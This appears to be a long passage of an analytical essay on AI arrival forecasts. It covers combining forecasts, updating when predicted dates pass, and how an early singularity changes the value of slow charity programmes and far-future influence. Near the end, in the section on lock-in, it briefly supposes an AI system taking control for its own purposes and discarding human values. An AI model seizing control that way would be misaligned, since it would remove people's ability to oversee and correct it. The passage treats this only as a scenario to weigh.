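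A simple remedy is to combine related forecasts first and give the group the weight of a single forecast. If four people who rely on METR's report say 70%, and a fifth who relies on something else says 10%, the plain average is 58%. Treating the four as one source lowers it to 40%. This overcorrects slightly if the four interpreted the report independently, because their agreement is then some evidence that they read it correctly.

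### Averages and geometric means

Once the duplicates are out of the way, the forecaster still has to choose a rule for combining 70% with 10%. The average of the probabilities is 40%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 7/3 and 1/9, so the pooled odds are

$$\sqrt{\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{1}{9}} \approx 0.51$$

which is a probability of about 34%.

The average is right if one of the two numbers comes from the correct model and we have no idea which. Each number is then equally likely to be correct, so 70% and 10% combine to 40%. Epoch AI averaged its five models, which start from different assumptions, for this reason. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the same rule for someone who trusts two experts but can't tell which to believe.

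The geometric mean is better suited to combining forecasts from people who have each considered everything they know. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) interpret it as averaging the strength of the experts' evidence. Neyman notes in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) that it also gives a lot of weight to very low probabilities. If the more sceptical forecaster says 0.1% instead of 10%, the average falls only from 40% to 35%, but the geometric mean falls from 34% to 5%. This helps if the sceptic knows something important but hurts if the sceptic is just overconfident.

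According to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), geometric pooling has done very well on real forecasts. It also gives the same answer whether the forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose we observe evidence that is twice as likely if SAR is about to arrive as if it isn't. The geometric mean becomes about 50% either way. The arithmetic mean becomes 50% if each forecaster updates first, and 57% if we update the mean instead.

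This inconsistency disappears if we assume that one of the two models is correct and update their weights as well as their forecasts. The new evidence was more likely under the 70% model, so that model's weight should rise from 50% to 61%. The weighted average of the updated forecasts is then also 57%.

For arrival dates, averaging the probabilities is often the safer choice, because much of the disagreement is about which model is right. If one model gives a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years and another gives one in a million, the average is 25%, while the geometric mean is about 0.1%. Someone who finds the two models equally believable should prepare for a 25% chance.

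Tammet and colleagues show that for two equally weighted forecasts, the average and the geometric mean always fall on the same side of 50%, so the choice between them doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether arrival is more likely than not. But it can matter for a precaution that is worth taking only if the chance is above 37%. Forecasts of 70% and 10% average to 40%, which would justify the precaution, while their geometric mean is below 37%.

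Either rule should be applied to each forecaster's probability of arrival by a given date, not to their medians. If one forecaster's median is 2028 and another's is 2060, averaging the medians gives 2044, which both may consider unlikely.

### Two distributions for later use

The median of the pooled distribution is still not enough to make a decision. Suppose one forecast gives a 45% chance of arrival in 3 years, 10% in 10 years and 45% in 30, while another gives 5%, 50% and 45% for the same dates. Both have a median of 10 years. A two-year project worth 7 units of good would finish before arrival under either forecast. A five-year project worth 10 units, but only if it finishes before arrival, has an expected value of 5.5 units under the first forecast and 9.5 under the second, so it is the better choice only under the second.

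The comparisons of actions below use two invented distributions, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Neither is a forecast. Both give the overall chance that the singularity arrives, including the effect of any deliberate slowdown.

| Years from now | Early: arrives then | Early: still not arrived | Late: arrives then | Late: still not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 70% | 5% | 95% |
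| 10 | 30% | 40% | 15% | 80% |
| 30 | 25% | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 15% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

Each survival probability holds until the next date in the table. In the early distribution, for example, the chance that the singularity has not arrived stays at 70% between 3 and 10 years from now. The median is 10 years in the early distribution and 30 in the late one.

The last date stands in for "much later or never". Even forecasters known for early dates have kept a long tail of this kind. Before the November revisions, Kokotajlo's 80% range for artificial superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, according to a comment on *Broad Timelines*. Alexander keeps some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is wrong about everything. In the early distribution, the tail has only a 15% chance but accounts for more than half of the 26-year average wait. Removing the tail would also make a mistake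 impossible to correct, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

### When a date passes

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, consider someone looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. If each drawer is equally likely, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 67% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven. But the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 17% and then 33%.

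The early distribution behaves similarly. If three years pass without a singularity, the chance of arrival at the ten-year date, by then seven years away, rises from 30% to 43%. But those three years are also evidence against the early distribution as a whole. Someone who began with equal trust in the two distributions should lower the early one's weight from 50% to 42%, and then to 33% if the ten-year date also passes without a singularity.

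A missed date counts more heavily against a forecaster who gave it a higher probability. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 at 60% and another puts it at 10%. If SAR has not arrived by then, the first forecaster gave that outcome a 40% probability and the second gave it 90%, so the evidence favours the second by 2.25 to 1. If the first had said 95%, the evidence would favour the second by 18 to 1. If companies deliberately slowed down in the meantime, the missed date does not test a forecast that assumed no slowdown.

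The title of *AI 2027* is easy to mistake for a prediction. A co-author explains in the discussion of *Broad Timelines* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Kokotajlo later moved his median to 2028, but changing the nearly finished draft would have taken too much work. A quiet 2027 would be stronger evidence against the team's November 2026 forecasts than against *AI 2027*.

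One way to score forecasters is by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If SAR does not arrive in 2027, the two forecasters lose $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$ and $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$ points. If it does arrive, they lose 0.51 and 2.30. The difference between their scores is the logarithm of the ratio by which the evidence favours one over the other, and that ratio shows how far to shift their weights in the pool. A single event is a weak test, so a record of many shorter-term predictions is more useful.

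### Revising a forecast

Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* gives a limit on how far people can expect to change their minds. A person's current probability should equal the average of the values it might take after the next piece of evidence, so they can't consistently think there is more than a 50% chance that it will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold.

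Suppose someone puts the chance of SAR by the end of 2028 at 20%, but thinks the next big model has an 80% chance of raising that estimate to 40% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 10%. The weighted average of those outcomes is 34%, so the estimate should already be 34%. Carlsmith sees this mistake in people who become much more worried each time a company releases a better model. Their reaction makes sense if the improvement surprised them, but not if they could have predicted it.

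Someone who brought their dates forward because of METR's report should have been ready to push them back if METR had found no acceleration. Writing down an expectation beforehand also helps in judging whether a revision is justified. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a much smaller speed-up than METR found, so he had a clear reason to revise. Mowshowitz thinks many others were only catching up with what the companies had already said.

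The AI Futures forecasters moved their dates earlier three times in 2026. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasters had been reacting too slowly. Carlsmith's rule also applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date, which can move later predictably. With a constant hazard rate, for example, the median moves later as time passes without the event.

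### What to watch in the next year

Another record on a coding test would be weak evidence about the date, because people with early and late views both expect one. An announcement by Anthropic that AI has dramatically accelerated its research would also be weak evidence, since the company has already told investors that this may happen soon. Progress after such an announcement would be more informative. Cotra's naive extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, which would bring superintelligence by about November 2027.

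| Observation by late 2027 | Favours early dates | Favours late dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of progress | well above twice its old rate, and rising | still about twice, or lower |
| Pace at other leading companies | catches up with Anthropic's | stays close to the old trend |
| Task length at 80% reliability in OpenAI's own research | over an hour | under half an hour |
| AI systems designing new research | experts find the results useful | experts still reject them |

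The third row extends the calculation from OpenAI's figures, which gave an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes in October 2026. At the growth rate since March, that horizon would reach about 23 minutes a year later. If it doubled every five months, as the 50% horizon did, it would reach about 85 minutes. Naam expects the gap between real work and the benchmark forecasts to keep growing, so a result near 85 minutes would be strong evidence against his view.

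Some of this evidence may never become public or may be hard to interpret. The full title of METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes the capabilities most relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Flat scores on an old test that the best models have nearly mastered are not a reason to forecast a later date.

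## Valuing benefits that arrive years from now

Much of the good that charities and governments do is spread over many years. Better schooling raises a person's income over a whole career, and a law against cages protects hens for as long as it stays in force. In 2022 Tristan Cook argued that people who fund this kind of work should consider AI arrival dates, even if they don't want to fund work on AI. Commenting on *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?* (freedomandutility, 2022), a discussion among effective altruists, he said that most people working on other causes seemed to ignore the dates.

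Cook starts with an extreme case, in which a funder knows that AGI is a year away and that nothing a slow programme does will matter afterwards. That funder should give all the money to programmes that help at once. The reasoning still applies, in a weaker form, when the date is uncertain. A funder who sees a 50% chance of arrival next year should spend more on fast programmes than one who sees a 10% chance. This matters because many of the most cost-effective programmes are slow, and they appear so cost-effective because their benefits add up over decades. An early singularity would cut those benefits short. This would be an abrupt case of wash-out, the fading of an action's effects as later events override them.

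To put a number on this, multiply each year's benefit by that year's survival probability and add up the results:

$$V = \sum_t b_t\,S(t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the benefit in year $t$ and $S(t)$ is the survival probability. Programme A produces 20 units of benefit in its first year and nothing after that. Programme B produces nothing for ten years and then 1 unit a year from year 10 to year 50. The table shows the value of each programme under the early and late distributions introduced above.

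| | No singularity | Late distribution | Early distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Programme B | 40 | 24 | 11 |

On the early distribution, B's first twenty years of benefits count at 40% and the next twenty at 15%, for a total of 8 + 3 = 11. B is twice as good as A if there is no singularity, slightly better on the late distribution, and just over half as good on the early one.

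B's 11 is an average of very different outcomes. B has a 60% chance of doing no good before the singularity, a 25% chance of doing 20 units of good (the same as A), and a 15% chance of doing all 40.

The median dates alone would be misleading here too. The early median of 10 years would make B worthless, and the late median of 30 years would make it worth the same as A. Someone who trusts the two distributions equally should value B at 17.5 and prefer A. B is better only for someone who gives the early distribution less than about 30% of the weight.

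### What survives arrival

So far B's benefits have stopped completely when the singularity arrives. If a fraction $f$ of the remaining benefit survives, the formula becomes

$$V = \sum_t b_t\,\bigl[S(t) + f\,(1-S(t))\bigr]$$

On the early distribution, 29 of B's 40 units are at risk from the singularity. If a fraction $f$ of those units survives, B is worth $11 + 29f$, which equals A's 20 when $f$ is about 31%. A funder who expects an early singularity but thinks a third of the at-risk units will survive should still choose B, so the choice depends as much on how much of the benefit survives as on when the singularity comes.

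If the singularity kills everyone, $f$ is zero for every programme, including those that save lives, because the benefit of saving a child is the decades of life that follow. A child who would otherwise live 60 more years could expect about 20 of them under the early distribution and 38 under the late one.

Some benefits could become pointless if AI makes people rich. A programme that raises wages by a tenth, for example, would then do little for them. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to \$1 Billion* (2026) gives this as a secondary reason for the increase. The grant-maker, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for global health giving. Its main reason is that it expects more money from other donors.

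But the wealth may not reach the people such programmes help. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a call for proposals from June 2026, describes a future in which AI automates the call centres and outsourced programming that poor countries might have used to grow richer, while manufacturing moves back to rich countries. Poor countries' governments would then collect less tax and have less to spend on health. Improving a child's health or education might then matter more than it would have without AI, although the job it prepared the child for might be gone.

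Even a good outcome could take time to spread. A commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (OscarD, 2022) pointed out that the poorest countries might feel little effect from transformative AI (TAI) for years. If B's benefits continued for ten years after arrival, its value on the early distribution would rise from 11 to 17.4, and a delay of 13 years would make it equal to A's. Another commenter doubted that the delay could be long unless some scientific problems turned out to be very hard. The length of the delay probably depends on the benefit. AI could design a drug quickly, but somebody would still have to test, approve and make it, then deliver it to village clinics.

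For some slow investments, $f$ could be above 1. Coefficient Giving's example is clinical trial infrastructure in poor countries, which takes a long time to build and would be far more useful if AI suddenly produced decades' worth of new treatments. If arrival doubled the value of B's remaining benefits, B would be worth 69 units on the early distribution, more than it would be worth without a singularity. The same may be true of owning assets. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a 2025 forum discussion, one commenter suggested that people's wealth after AGI might depend mostly on what they owned before it. In that case, a grant that left a poor family owning land or shares would hold its value better than one that paid for training.

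### Bostrom's case for very long lives

Saving a life now could be worth far more than usual if the person lives to see a singularity that goes well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom provides numbers for this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), though he was asking when people alive today should want superintelligence, considering only their own interests.

He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, roughly the risk that healthy people in their early twenties face in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another $1/0.0007$, or about 1,400 years, on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability $x$ of killing everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

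$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This is true for any risk below 97%.

For the child with sixty years to live, the early distribution gives an 85% chance that the singularity arrives within that time. If, as before, half of all arrivals kill everyone and the other half bring 1,400-year lives, saving the child adds about 615 expected years instead of 60. The possibility of a singularity makes the child's life more valuable to save as long as the chance of a good outcome is above about 3%.

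These results depend heavily on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Bostrom calculates that if people care 3% less about each successive year, his mortality rates make the 1,400-year life worth about 33 years of present life and the 40-year life worth 18, which lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. He also considers the case where people value extra years less the more they already have, since few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. With a typical estimate of this effect from health economics, the long life is worth 14 times the short one instead of 35 times, and the acceptable risk falls only to 93%. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

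Bostrom mainly considers how long to wait while safety work reduces the risk. Delay is harmful because about 170,000 people die every day. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment and use that time to study the real system. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by leading developers to work in secret. He also notes that people who are old, ill or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

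One of his examples describes a use for slow medical research that Cook's argument leaves out. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, even without AGI, they could wait 50 years for safer AI and face less risk of death than people face over ten years today. An anti-ageing treatment developed before a singularity would therefore be valuable partly because it would make a delay easier to accept.

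The prospect of very long lives strengthens the case for bed nets over programmes that raise incomes, but it strengthens the case for AI safety work even more. If eight billion people could each gain 1,400 years, raising the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point adds an expected 112 billion years of life. An employee of a bed-net charity, commenting in freedomandutility's discussion, said the "obvious" suggestion was to stop and work on AI safety instead. Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist, and including future generations would put much more weight on avoiding extinction.

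### GiveWell's discount rate

Charity evaluators already reduce the value of later benefits, usually with a constant yearly discount rate. GiveWell (2020), which recommends charities based on detailed cost-effectiveness models, added three parts to get a 4% rate for gains in people's income.

| Reason for discounting | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| People will be richer later, so extra income will help them less | 1.7% |
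| Early gains bring further benefits, such as less stress and better nutrition | 0.9% |
| Unforeseen events may stop the benefits from happening ("temporal uncertainty") | 1.4% |

GiveWell added nothing for preferring benefits sooner. The 1.4% is its judgement of the yearly chance that the benefit is wiped out by an event such as a catastrophe, political instability or a major change in economic structure. A singularity could be any of these. The rate implies a 50% chance of losing the benefit within 50 years. Discounting at 1.4% alone makes Programme B worth about 27 units.

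OscarD argued that this was too low for anyone who took AI forecasts seriously. Cotra's 2022 median of 2040 corresponds to a constant hazard rate of 3.8% a year, and the 2022 AI Impacts survey's median of 2059 corresponds to 1.9%. B would be worth 14 units at the first rate and 23 at the second, and A is worth more than B at rates above about 2.4%. OscarD did not insist on Cotra's date, but thought GiveWell should explain why it disagreed with people who had studied the subject. Forecasts have since moved earlier.

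Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, which GiveWell commissioned in 2023, recommended keeping the 1.4%, with low confidence. It found the figure roughly in line with the 0.1% to 2.3% a year that related organisations used for existential risk. But existential risk leaves out a singularity that makes everyone rich, which would also make an income gain worthless. The review recommended raising the total to 4.3%, because of a slightly higher forecast for income growth in poor countries.

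The 1.7% assumes that consumption grows by 3% a year. If a funder who adds a separate rate for AI raised the 1.7% to allow for an AI boom, and also raised the rate for temporal uncertainty because abundance would make income gains redundant, it would count the same event twice.

Ord and Wiblin (2013), in *Should we discount future health benefits when considering cost-effectiveness?*, object to using any constant rate to represent uncertainty. For the early distribution, a constant rate of just under 5% a year gives Programme B its correct value of 11. But at that rate, a programme that produced 1 unit a year from year 10 to year 100 would be worth only 12.7, compared with 18.5 under the distribution itself. The constant rate keeps discounting later benefits at the same pace, although the early distribution gives no chance of a singularity between years 30 and 100. OscarD's companion post,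 *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, proposes a probability distribution over discount rates, which partly solves this because the low rates preserve more of the value of distant benefits.

GiveWell has also treated health differently from income. In 2020 it did not discount deaths averted at all, and Rethink Priorities reported in 2023 that GiveWell discounted health benefits by only the 1.4%. SoGive, another charity analyst, criticised GiveWell for applying temporal uncertainty inconsistently to different outcomes. Applying it equally would be right if extinction were the only danger, because extinction ends both lives and incomes. But if AI makes people rich, the income gain loses its value while a child whose life was saved is still alive, so the two benefits need different treatment.

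### Bed nets and deworming

The discount rate matters most for deworming, because most of the estimated value of treating children for intestinal worms comes from their higher earnings as adults. SoGive found that raising GiveWell's rate from 4% to 5% lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of one deworming charity by 18%, from 13.5 times that of giving people cash to 11 times. OscarD calculated that a rate of 7%, which allows for the date Cotra forecast in 2022 and for other upheavals, would lower it by about 45%.

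The value of bed nets is less sensitive to the singularity's date than that of deworming because nets also prevent deaths from malaria within a few years. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, from December 2025, puts long-term effects on income at 20–30% of the benefits of its top charities. The estimates here assume that these effects make up 25% of the benefits of nets and 100% of those of deworming, and that the extra income arrives evenly between years 15 and 55. If a singularity makes the income redundant but the recipients survive, nets keep 81% of their value on the early distribution and deworming keeps 24%. Deworming's estimated value before this adjustment would therefore have to be 3.3 times that of nets for the two to be equal after it, or 1.6 times on the late distribution.

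If the singularity kills everyone, it also cuts short the lives that nets save, so nets lose most of their advantage over deworming. Assuming that each child saved would otherwise have lived for sixty more years, deworming then needs to look only 1.3 times as good as nets on the early distribution, and 1.1 times as good on the late one. A funder who expects extinction therefore has little reason to switch from deworming to nets, even if they expect the singularity to come early.

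GiveWell said in reply to a question from Daniel Kokotajlo that a 10% discount rate would lower the estimated income benefits of all its top charities but probably not change which ones it recommends. This is a large increase, since the extra six percentage points are equivalent to about even odds of an upheaval within ten years. The list is stable because all four charities on it mainly prevent deaths, and the adjustment affects them similarly. This is less reassuring for a funder choosing between nets and education. Founders Pledge's *We should value income doublings equally across time and place* notes that many of the programmes it assesses, including education, raise incomes only decades later.

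### Climate and farm animals

The table shows what share of a programme's benefit would come before the singularity. The benefit dates are invented, and each benefit is spread evenly over its period.

| Programme | Benefits arrive in years | Late distribution | Early distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare reform | 2 to 22 | 86% | 54% |
| Alternative-protein research | 15 to 45 | 60% | 28% |
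| Childhood programme that raises adult income | 15 to 55 | 55% | 24% |
| Cutting carbon dioxide emissions | 10 to 100 | 49% | 21% |

Cuts to carbon dioxide emissions lose the most value if a singularity comes early, because the gas stays in the air for so long that much of the harm from a tonne emitted today comes late in the century or after it. Someone who expects an early singularity could shift towards work that helps sooner. Methane breaks down in about a decade, so cutting it slows warming quickly, and flood defences protect people as soon as they are finished. How much value a carbon dioxide cut keeps depends on which harm it prevents. Advanced AI might make it cheap to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but an ice sheet or a lost species would be harder to restore.

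People trying to help farm animals often choose between reforms, such as getting companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and research into meat substitutes that might make factory farming uneconomic. To be as valuable as reform, research has to promise nearly twice as much good on the early distribution and 1.4 times as much on the late one. Another disadvantage of research is that AI could quickly repeat it. Coefficient Giving suggests that health funders might move away from areas AI will speed up and concentrate on likely bottlenecks. For meat substitutes, that would mean spending less on laboratory research and more on getting regulatory approval and learning to produce them in large factories.

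The assumption that benefits stop on arrival may also be less plausible for animals than for people. A commenter in the 2025 discussion pointed out that AGI could go well for humans but not for animals. Rich people with very capable machines might keep eating factory-farmed meat, in which case a welfare law or a cheap meat substitute would still help animals long after the table's cutoff date.

### Slow programmes as a hedge

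One reply to Cook is that organisations working on health and poverty should ignore the predicted dates. A commenter in freedomandutility's discussion called these organisations "hedge organizations" that exist in case the singularity does not happen, and said they should plan for a world without it. The commenter added that the singularity would invalidate their models anyway.

This is a good reason to have such organisations, but it does not favour B over A. Programme A does its 20 units of good whether or not the singularity comes, so it is already a hedge. B does more good than A only if the singularity takes more than 30 years to arrive, which has a 15% chance on the early distribution and 40% on the late one. The survival probability already weights those cases correctly.

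The reply works better as an argument for dividing the labour. A large funder can use the dates to decide how much money goes to slow programmes, and leave the people who run them to do their best for an ordinary future. If those people also discounted the programmes' later benefits because of AI, the same risk would count against the programmes twice. The bed-net employee said that AI dates made no difference to the daily work of distributing nets, and that new vaccines, insecticides and genetically altered mosquitoes were more relevant. That can be true even if the charity's donors are right to think about the dates.

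The funder can also split its money between the two programmes. The first grants in any field usually do more good than later ones, because they pay for the best opportunities. If, as in the example, the next grant to B would do twice as much good as the next grant to A before allowing for a singularity, the early distribution makes the grant to A better. The funder should then move money from B to A until the next grant to each does the same expected good, which could happen well before B has lost all its funding.

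## Valuing influence on the far future

So far, we have counted only the good a programme does for the people or animals it sets out to help. But a child saved from malaria may grow up to run a company or a ministry, and her decisions there may affect people the programme never reached. Effective altruists call these indirect consequences flow-through effects. They could be larger than the direct benefits, and some might outlast a singularity.

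### The 2013 debate on flow-through effects

In GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, argued that economic development improves the world in ways nobody plans. Nearly every measure of quality of life has risen since the Industrial Revolution, and rich countries do better than poor ones on most of them. Wealth also seems to help people organize against problems that growth creates, such as acid rain. Karnofsky accepted that humanity might face less risk of catastrophe if it had never developed technology at all, but he thought faster progress looked safer than slower progress from the present onward.

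Toby Ord objected in the comments that a correlation between wealth and welfare doesn't show how much one causes the other, and that even a real effect could be tiny. The world economy produced about \$70 trillion a year, so a donor would have to create an enormous amount of wealth to make a noticeable difference. Nick Beckstead, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued that counting indirect effects wouldn't change how programmes rank if those effects are usually proportional to direct ones. A programme that does ten times as much direct good would then also do about ten times as much indirect good.

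Karnofsky answered with a hypothetical example. A donor can attempt an easy problem, with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, or a hard one, with a 0.1% chance of saving a million. Counting only direct effects, the hard problem is better, with 1,000 expected lives saved compared with 100. Karnofsky then assumed that 1% of the people saved go on to attempt the remaining problem, each with the donor's chance of success. Solving the easy problem would then lead ten people to attempt the hard one, and together they would have about a 1% chance of solving it. He concluded that the easy problem was about ten times as good as the hard one. His figures make it only 10% better, at 1,100 expected lives to 1,001, because the donor has only a 10% chance of solving the easy problem.

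Even that small lead depends on having enough time before a singularity. If the ten helpers are children who need 20 years to grow up and train, and a singularity before then makes their help irrelevant, the easy problem is worth 900 expected lives under the late distribution and 500 under the early one. The hard problem is worth more in both cases. Beckstead pointed out that the example also needs a second problem whose solution would change the world, and Karnofsky conceded this.

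That August the two men discussed the subject by phone with Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Robert Wiblin. In *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), a transcript of the call, Christiano said that people understand very little about the long-run effects of reducing poverty or speeding up technology, and that more research would be worthwhile. Another participant suggested that GiveWell put less effort into estimating how many deaths a bed net prevents and instead ask how fewer infant deaths would change a country in "50 or 100 or 1000 years". Karnofsky agreed that the question was important but expected the answers to be too uncertain to change what GiveWell investigated. He added that the people who did most for the distant future had often made something useful without thinking about that future, and that many such efforts together had made it possible to imagine settling other planets.

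Shulman described how hard it is to choose between total output and income per person as a measure. Total output funds research, while peace and good government seem to accompany higher income per person. India and Pakistan are large enough to afford nuclear weapons although many of their people are poor, so raising total output without raising income per person could make the world less stable.

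Nobody on the call said how much time was left before a transition to advanced AI. Apart from the 50 to 1,000 years, the main period anyone mentioned was "the next century". *Effective Altruism and Flow-Through Effects* (2013), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shulman worked, connects the subject to AI. MIRI hoped to do good through its effects on the invention of AGI, but the summary gives no date either. The missing date matters because the inventions Karnofsky had in mind took generations to have their full effect.

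In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argued that what matters most is the path our descendants follow over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. Helping someone now could therefore matter mainly through its "ripple effects" on that path. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Luke Muehlhauser (2013) gave an example he considered possible but unlikely. Curing iodine deficiency in India might produce thousands of additional first-rate thinkers two generations later, and they might help humanity through a dangerous century. If two generations means 50 years, the thinkers produced by a programme started today would have a 40% chance of arriving before a singularity on the late distribution, and a 15% chance on the early one.

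In the same interview, Beckstead listed what helps a civilisation handle a crisis, including cooperation, intelligence, good tools, access to information and good motives. He said the outcome sometimes depends on a few people, such as heads of state or the managers of the Manhattan Project, and it is hard to know beforehand who they will be. But if the crisis is ten years away, nearly all of these people are already adults, so vaccines and primary schools can no longer do much to prepare them.

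### How later events cancel present influence

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney models wash-out and compares two ways of spending \$1 million. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, public health work in poor countries would add 10,000 years of healthy life, while research on preventing pandemics would slightly reduce the risk that civilisation ends.

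The research keeps its value only as long as the world remains different because of it. Tarsney calls an outside event that ends this difference an "exogenous nullifying event". A war could destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, if a pandemic had destroyed that civilisation without the research, another might eventually have replaced it. After either event, the world would be in the same state with or without the research.

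In simplified form, the expected value is

$$V = p\int_0^{\infty} v(t)\,e^{-rt}\,dt$$

where $p$ is the increase in the chance of survival, $v(t)$ is the yearly value of a surviving civilisation, and $r$ is the yearly rate of nullifying events. If $v$ is constant, this is $pv/r$. Suppose that civilisation produces 8 billion years of healthy life each year and that $r$ is 1%. The difference then lasts 100 years on average, and the research beats the health programme if it raises the chance of survival by more than 1 in 80 million. If $r$ is one in a million, the difference lasts a million years, and 1 in 800 billion is enough.

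The rate matters even more if civilisation grows. If it spread through space at a constant speed, it would occupy a volume proportional to $t^3$ and the integral would be proportional to $1/r^4$, so halving the rate would multiply the value by 16 instead of 2.

In a talk about the paper, Tarsney said that the case for trying to influence the far future mostly survives in his model, but may depend on very small probabilities of astronomical payoffs. In the constant case, for example, if there is a 99% chance that $r$ is 1% and a 1% chance that it is one in a million, the difference lasts about 10,100 years on average. Almost all of that average comes from the less likely value. Anyone who distrusts decisions based on remote possibilities will therefore want a reason to think that $r$ could be that low.

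### How a singularity could preserve it

Advanced AI might provide a way to influence the far future through lock-in, the fixing of values, institutions or power relations for a very long time. According to *What is lock-in*, the physicist Jess Riedel uses the term for values held by an AGI that is the world's highest decision-maker and never changes them. Under a looser definition, lock-in means only that some property of the world will very probably last for a very long time.

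*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers what has undermined stable regimes in the past, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favour new values. AGI could prevent much of this instability. Human founders die and their successors never share all of their aims, but an AI system doesn't age, and an institution could keep exact copies of its original goals and compare later systems with them. AI staff would not rebel if their designers had given them the right goals. If the institution also had enough power to defend itself against everyone else, few things could remove it.

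The summary of *AGI and Lock-in* claims that AGI-based institutions could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This claim is about what the technology would allow, and it assumes that people can build AGI with stable goals, which they may not know how to do when the first systems appear. Lock-in would not necessarily be good, since the same methods could preserve a dictatorship.

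Karnofsky had earlier conceded in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. The 2022 paper supplies much of the missing argument, but there is no historical case to test it against, because no institution has lasted even ten thousand years.

Whether an influence survives a singularity depends mostly on who holds power afterwards and what they want. Governments that used AI to enforce a settlement among themselves could preserve the laws and values of the time. An AI system that took control for its own purposes would have no reason to keep them, so the only influence that mattered would be on whether it took control. If companies and states went on competing, they might gradually drop any value that reduced their wealth or military strength. People could also deliberately leave the biggest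 decisions open, in which case later decision-makers would consider present values but might not adopt them.

The same technology is therefore compatible with both extremes, which is one reason not to think of AI only as a possible cause of extinction. In a forum comment, Beckstead recommended grouping AI with long-term lock-in and path dependence instead of with global catastrophic risks.

### Fast and slow influence

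Suppose an action changes what a society values or how it governs itself. The change fades at a continuous rate of 2% a year until the singularity arrives, and whatever remains then lasts. If arrival comes after $t_i$ years with probability $p_i$, the expected share that lasts is

$$\sum_i p_i\,e^{-0.02\,t_i}$$

About 94% of the influence remains after 3 years, 82% after 10, 55% after 30 and 14% after 100. Weighting these figures by the chance of arrival on each date gives an average of 69% for the early distribution and 44% for the late one.

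Now suppose another action takes 15 years to build its influence and has no value if the singularity arrives sooner, as it does in the 3-year and 10-year cases. Its influence starts to fade only after year 15, so 74% remains if the singularity arrives in year 30 and 18% if it arrives in year 100. The expected share remaining at arrival is 21% under the early distribution and 37% under the late one.

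Under the early distribution, influence that acts immediately is therefore worth about 3.2 times as much as slow influence of the same initial strength, but under the late distribution it is worth only 1.2 times as much. The table gives results for other fade rates.

| Fade per year | Early: at once | Early: after 15 years | Advantage | Late: at once | Late: after 15 years | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
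| 0.5% | 89% | 33% | 2.7 | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 69% | 21% | 3.2 | 44% | 37% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 35% | 6% | 6.2 | 11% | 9% | 1.3 |

The fade rate strongly affects how much influence survives. Under the late distribution, however, it barely changes the comparison between fast and slow action, so someone who expects a late singularity can choose between them without knowing the rate. Under the early distribution, rapid fading makes the advantage of acting fast much larger.

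Nobody has a good estimate of how fast influence fades. At 2% a year, half of it is gone after 35 years, while at 0.07% a year that takes about a thousand years. A commenter on *Can we influence the values of our descendants* doubts that historical studies of persistence can settle the question, because they trace narrow, measurable traits, while most of what matters about values is hard to measure. The commenter also notes that many religions have lasted a very long time.

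The example also assumes that influence fades at a fixed rate per calendar year. If society changes ten times as fast during the last two years before arrival, influence fades as much in those two years as it otherwise would in twenty, and the amount that survives falls by a further 30%. This reduces the value of both actions by the same proportion if both are finished before those two years begin. It favours work that people can still do during the final two years, because its effect has less time to fade.

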